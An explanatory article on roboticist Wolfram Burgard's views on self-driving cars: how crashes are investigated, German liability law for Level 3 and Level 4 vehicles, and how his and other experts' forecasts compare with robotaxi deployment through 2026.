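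Crash statistics are not enough once something has gone wrong. An investigator can't tell from a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles why one car failed to brake. An engineer who doesn't know why a car passed a school bus can't be confident that a correction will work, or that it won't cause other problems. A court may have to decide whether a defect caused a particular person's injury, and it can't determine that from the number of injuries avoided elsewhere.

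None of these people needs an explanation in words from the car, and Burgard pointed out that such explanations would be unreliable, because when someone asks a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) why a robot did something, the answer may simply be a story the model has generated. He still thought this was a step towards understanding. In a crash investigation, though, a plausible but false story could be worse than no explanation.

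Recordings are better evidence because they can show what the sensors measured, which objects the software detected and what path it planned. Engineers can then replay the scene with one change, such as removing the glare from the road, to see whether the software brakes. This may identify the cause even if nobody can interpret the network's individual calculations. Burgard's suggestion is therefore reasonable if it means that a safe car doesn't have to explain its decisions in conversation, but too permissive if it means that nobody has to find out why it crashed.

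### Who answers for a crash

In 2019 Burgard told Scherger that artificial intelligence always raised the question of control and responsibility. He said that anyone who allows autonomous vehicles on public roads has "to be extremely careful", and that researchers must bring such systems into society safely. Burgard belonged to the Responsible AI research group at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies. Its members discussed the subject with the public during a robotics conference that he organized that June. The handbook he later co-edited has a section on liability, but Christiane Wendehorst and Jan von Hein wrote that section's two chapters. Burgard does not appear to have said publicly who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes.

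German law has fairly detailed rules on this. Suppose an operator puts a Level 4 taxi into service in Munich in January 2027. Its software mistakes the reflection in a large mirror for open road, and the taxi hits the cyclist carrying the mirror, breaking the cyclist's leg.

The cyclist would normally claim against the taxi's keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, which here is the operator. A keeper is liable for injuries that arise from the vehicle's operation, even if it did nothing wrong. An exception applies for force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, but Diestel argues in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, a dissertation on crash liability, that a steering error by the car's own system doesn't qualify. So the cyclist can get compensation, normally from the keeper's insurer, without finding out why the software failed. The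 amount may be lower if the cyclist was partly to blame.

A driver, unlike a keeper, is liable only if at fault. Germany created a legal framework for Level 3 cars in 2017 and for Level 4 cars in 2021, as Bergmann (2026) sets out in *Autonomous Vehicles Liability*. The 2017 amendment lets the driver of a Level 3 car look away from the road, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals or when the need is obvious. Bergmann cites a figure of ten seconds for taking over, from the German motor transport authority. The taxi is a Level 4 car, so there is no driver to claim against. If it had been a Level 3 car and the person at the wheel had ignored a signal to take over, that person would probably be liable as well.

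The taxi does have a technical supervisor, which the 2021 amendment requires for Level 4 vehicles. These vehicles may operate only in approved areas. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it all the time. A supervisor who approved a manoeuvre without checking the information from the car could be liable. In this crash the taxi sent no request for help, so there is probably no such claim.

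The keeper's insurer may then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The cause of the crash matters at this point, because the insurer has to show that the taxi was defective. A crash alone does not prove this, since the law does not require a car to avoid every accident. Diestel, who writes about Level 5 cars, proposes that a manufacturer's fleet should cause at most half the average damage costs of human-driven vehicles. A fleet with Waymo's record would probably meet that standard. But Diestel also asks what safety people could expect from the individual car in the situation that led to the crash, so a manufacturer whose fleet has an excellent average could still lose the case over the mirror.

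New product liability rules should make the insurer's task easier. An EU directive requires member states to have them in national law by 9 December 2026. The German parliament passed its act in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the act is due to take effect on 9 December. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

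The German act treats software, including AI, as a product in its own right. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that the act eases the burden of proof for consumers and changes the rules on disclosing evidence. The act covers only products that enter the market or go into service from 9 December 2026, so it would apply to this taxi but not to one already on the road. For the older taxi, the insurer would have to rely on the existing 1989 product liability act or on general negligence law. Lawyers have disputed whether software alone is a product under the 1989 act, but Diestel has no doubt that a complete car is one.

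The taxi might also have left the factory safe and acquired the fault in an update two months later. Januschewsky explains that under the new rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software. The insurer's experts would want the recordings from the crash and both versions of the program. If the old version brakes for the mirror in a replay and the new one doesn't, they have good evidence that the update introduced the fault.

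## When self-driving cars will be common: his expectations and events to 2026

Germany has had rules for driverless taxis since 2021, but Burgard has talked only a few times about how soon such cars will spread, usually in answer to a broader question about robots. German newspapers and broadcasters do not appear to have published a forecast from him that gives a date for self-driving cars. Table.Media's *Robotics expert* (2025), an interview with him, is about humanoid robots.

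### Four milestones

Forecasts about self-driving cars often seem to contradict each other because they are about different things. At least four achievements go by the same name:

1. A car carries a passenger through one area without a driver. The company can choose easy streets, map them in advance and stay off the road in bad weather.
2. Companies sell such rides in many cities. They have to repeat the mapping and testing in each one, and find enough customers to pay for it.
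3. People can buy a car that needs no driver on most roads. The owner now chooses the route, and no depot staff clean the sensors every night.
4. A car can drive anywhere a person can, which is Level 5.

A self-driving private car is much harder to build than a self-driving taxi because it has to cope with conditions, such as snow, that a taxi fleet can avoid. A taxi company that keeps its fleet in the depot on ten snowy days a year loses less than 3% of its working days, but a commuter whose car stops driving itself halfway home when it starts to snow still needs a steering wheel and a driving licence.

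In Autocar Pro's *The question of how the driver (in an autonomous car) gains confidence*, Lutz Eckstein, a professor of automotive engineering in Aachen, expected early driverless systems between 2020 and 2025, but only in restricted areas. He thought that a car anyone could buy and use everywhere was still relatively far off. His first prediction came true on time, at least in America, where Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020. Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt said in *Scientists discuss opportunities of autonomous driving* (2015) that no car would be able to drive itself everywhere and at all times even in the next thirty years. His forecast runs to 2045, and the success of robotaxis in Phoenix does not contradict it because they operate only in a limited area.

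### What Burgard expected

In June 2019 Scherger asked Burgard which use of artificial intelligence would change everyday life most in the coming years. He first mentioned people interacting with machines through cameras and speech, and the automation of German factories. He then said that "perhaps" cities would have far fewer parked cars, because all transport would be intelligently organised. He gave no year and did not say that the cars would be driverless, though he was working on driverless cars for Toyota at the time.

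To illustrate the remark, suppose 1,000 people each use their own car for an hour a day, and no more than 150 of the cars are ever on the road at once, so at least 850 are always parked. About 200 shared cars could serve everybody, allowing for some that are driving empty to the next passenger. Ordinary taxis could do this too, but they are expensive because each needs a driver. A city could end up with fewer parked cars but more traffic because of the empty trips.

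Nobody can check this prediction yet. The American safety agency's Waymo inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles, which is roughly the size of the largest American fleet. That is far too few to clear parked cars from the streets, since the fleet is spread over several metropolitan areas with millions of private cars each. Burgard also said "perhaps", so a city full of parked cars in 2035 wouldn't prove him wrong.

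In his 2022 chapter, Burgard wrote that "extensive innovations can be expected in the coming years" in self-driving cars and in transport systems for logistics. He was right, since robotaxi services have grown a great deal, but the prediction was so broad that it could hardly have turned out wrong. The chapter's passage on what artificial intelligence will do by 2030 covers production robots and highly skilled work such as diagnosing skin cancer. It does not mention cars, so it is not a forecast of driverless cars by that year.

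His most specific remarks date from August 2024, when Tian asked him about the next five to ten years in robotics. Burgard said that autonomous vehicles were already being deployed in some cities and regions "within safety frameworks". He expected "these technologies" to find broader uses in that period, particularly in factories, where people and robots would work together more often. But he said that a robust perception system could take more than a decade to build.

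Burgard's statement about the present was correct. *Autos mit inneren Werten* (Brandstetter, 2024), an article in the Max Planck Society's magazine, also described a driverless fleet in San Francisco, although there was none in Germany. He expected broader use by some point between 2029 and 2034. For cars, this has already happened, since Waymo's service grew severalfold within a year of the interview. The prediction is less impressive than this suggests, because the growth had started before he spoke and he didn't say how broad the use would be.

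The remark about perception is harder to interpret. Earlier in the interview he had complained that robots lack a sense of touch and force, which matters for a machine that washes dishes but hardly for a car, so he may have been thinking mainly of household robots. But he also said that his own probabilistic methods had been crucial for autonomous vehicles and that "we're still not robust enough in this area". If he meant cars too, the remark is still consistent with broader use before 2034. A robotaxi needs good perception only in a limited area, where it can check what it sees against a map, avoid snow, and stop when it is unsure. A private car on most roads needs something much closer to what he called robust. He did not define "robust", so the claim will be difficult to check even in 2034.

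Since then his public forecasts have been about other machines. In a talk in Beijing in August 2026, he said it would take several more years to build truly successful robots for homes and workplaces (transcribed in 杨, 2026, *德国国家工程院院士Wolfram Burgard：沉默的超级市场，当机器人成为家庭“新成员*). He did not mention self-driving cars.

### What other experts expected

Other researchers were more willing to name a date. In October 2016, Wolfgang Wahlster, then director of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, predicted that drivers of German cars would need to steer only occasionally within five years. He expected fully automated cars to take "at least another ten years" to win approval and acceptance in Germany. The Local's *Expert* (2016) reported both predictions under a headline about German cars driving themselves in five years, which overstated the first.

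Wahlster was nearly right about the first date but overestimated what the cars would do. In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz received German approval for a Level 3 system that could drive on motorways in slow traffic, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. On every other road the driver still had to drive. His second prediction gave only an earliest date, October 2026, so a long delay wouldn't prove it wrong.

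His reasons have held up less well than his dates. He expected delays from strict German licensing authorities and from carmakers who feared that selling an immature product would damage their reputations. Crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance system were in the news at the time, including one with a tourist bus on a German motorway. But parliament passed the law for Level 4 cars in 2021, only five years later, before German companies had such cars ready to sell. His point about strictness may still apply to the approval of individual vehicles, which is a separate step.

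While parliament was considering that law, Science Media Center's *Die Stufen zum autonomen Fahren* (2021) warned journalists not to expect too much from it. It said, correctly for Germany, that cars with empty driver's seats would not be filling city centres that summer because the technology was nowhere near ready.

In *Automatisiertes Fahren*, Steininger (2021) compared automated driving to fusion power, which researchers had been saying was about thirty years away since the 1950s. Mockers call this the "fusion constant". For automated driving, he wrote, the wait was always about ten years. Burgard's estimates of "five to ten years" and "more than a decade" fit this pattern fairly well. The comparison no longer works for robotaxis, since people in several cities can now order one, but it may still be fair for private cars.

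Illah Nourbakhsh, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was far more sceptical. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Autonomous driving is fiction* (2023), an interview first published in German in August 2022, he agreed that autonomous driving was still a fiction. He said the so-called driverless cars he saw in Pittsburgh usually had two people in them, with hands on the wheel. As a general statement, his view was already out of date, because Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix.

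One was about reliability. Companies advertised cars that were 98% automated, he said, but for an engineer this was a nightmare, because it left two unsafe minutes in every 100-minute drive. An earlier project supports his point. Burgard's 2022 chapter mentions No Hands Across America, in which a minivan crossed the United States largely by itself. The van, from Nourbakhsh's own university, steered itself for about 98% of the way in 1995. It took another 25 years for a driverless taxi service to open to the public.

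How bad the remaining 2% is depends on what the car does in those two minutes. Swerving into oncoming traffic would indeed be a nightmare, but if the car recognises the difficulty, stops in a safe place and calls for help, the passenger is only delayed. According to *Getting ready to roll*, an interview published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), German rules require the car to be in a safe state before it asks its control centre for help, and the request must not be urgent. These requirements don't help when the car fails to notice that anything is wrong.

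Nourbakhsh also listed small jobs that need a human, such as refuelling, entering a car wash, or getting a child's ball out from under the car. A taxi company can pay people to do most of these, so they are a better argument against privately owned cars without a steering wheel than against taxis without one.

He argued that the sensors made a driverless vehicle more expensive per mile than one with a paid driver. Some invented but plausible figures show when this would be true. If a driver costs €20 an hour and the taxi averages 20 kilometres an hour, including waiting time, the driver adds €1 per kilometre. Extra equipment costing €100,000 adds about €1.67 per kilometre if the car lasts 60,000 kilometres, but only €0.33 if it lasts 300,000. Remote helpers, cleaners and engineers add further costs. He may well be right about a small pilot fleet, then, but wrong about a large, busy one. Tobias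 Hesse, the transport researcher interviewed by DLR, conceded that autonomous driving had not yet proved lucrative, but called the cost a matter of scale and pointed to the shortage of drivers.

Nourbakhsh's boldest claim was that driverless cars would not work in mixed traffic, because driving involves constant social negotiation that engineers had disregarded. He wanted them to have their own lanes, as buses do. He was wrong about mixed traffic, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. Its cars share ordinary streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

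### Robotaxis in the United States and China

Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025, according to the German electronics magazine Markt & Technik (2025). That was five times as many as a year earlier, so it must have been providing about 50,000 a week shortly before Burgard's 2024 interview. The company had just added Silicon Valley to its service area and expanded in Austin with Uber. It planned to open in Atlanta that summer, and in Miami and Washington in 2026.

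Waymo's Atlanta service did open, and Atlanta is one of the five areas in the company's crash record. Paid robotaxi service therefore exists in several US cities, though whether five areas count as "many" is debatable. In China, the internet company Baidu also runs Level 4 robotaxis on public roads through its Apollo Go service.

Self-driving cars are not yet common. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and the 271 million driverless miles in Waymo's record are less than one ten-thousandth of that. Fivefold growth every year would make driverless cars common within about six years, but no company is likely to keep that up, because each new city needs cars, depots, maps and customers.

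There is much less to report about private cars. According to Markt & Technik, the agreement between Toyota and Waymo could lead to autonomous vehicles for private owners, but so far the agreement is only exploratory.

### Germany, and whether Europe is slower

Burgard has several times compared attitudes to robotics in different parts of the world. In 2019 he told Scherger that people in the United States and Japan seemed more positive about robots than Europeans. Steinke (2022), in *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams*, quoted him as saying that films and science fiction, where robots are rarely the good guys, probably contribute to their negative image, especially in Europe. In 2024 he told Tian that China and the United States were "more aggressive", while Europeans tended to be pessimistic and reluctant and often waited until things became clearer. He praised Europe's engineers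 in the same answer. All these remarks were about robotics in general, not self-driving cars specifically.

Germany's plans for driverless cars do look late and small beside the American figures. Two projects each aim to offer driverless rides in one area. Hamburg's Alike project, as Brandstetter described it in 2024, was to put automated shuttles on the road from 2026 and run them without a driver from 2030, ten years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. In Braunschweig, a small fleet of vehicles called U-Shift is due to start work in one district from 2027. Each has a U-shaped electric drive unit that can pick up a passenger capsule or a parcel capsule. The federal transport ministry is supporting the project with about €35 million.

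In Hengl's *Interview with Reinhard Stolle*, Stolle, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, was asked why autonomous vehicles had got stuck on their way to European roads. He called that description too negative but granted that there was "some truth to it". So Burgard's ranking fits what has happened on the road, though it is less certain that reluctance is the cause.

Hesse, one of four scientists whom the Science Media Center questioned for *Wie weit ist die Forschung mit dem autonomen Fahren?* (2021), gave a different explanation in a later interview with DLR. He said that the market drives access to the roads in the United States and the state mandates it in China, while Germany and Europe want comprehensive evidence of safety before they allow large-scale operation. German companies had meanwhile concentrated on Levels 2 and 3. He did not think Germany was badly placed,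 since it had the law and much of the technology. But he said it needed the courage to try things out, with simpler permits for experiments and larger test fleets, which is quite close to Burgard's complaint.

Money probably matters too. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in one funding round in October 2024, roughly 150 times the ministry's contribution in Braunschweig. Investors' caution might reflect the reluctance Burgard described, but it might equally arise because Europe has no company like Waymo's parent, Alphabet, which can pay for fifteen years of losses from its advertising business.

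Japan is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on attitudes. Burgard had named it as a country that likes robots, and Toyota had the money and the engineers, yet Toyota turned to Waymo. Germany passed a national law for Level 4 cars in 2021, which is surprising for a country that supposedly waits until everything is clear. A better test would come when a company with a proven service applies to run it in a German city. A quick permit followed by empty cars would support Burgard's explanation, while a wait of years for a permit despite queues of passengers would support Hesse's.
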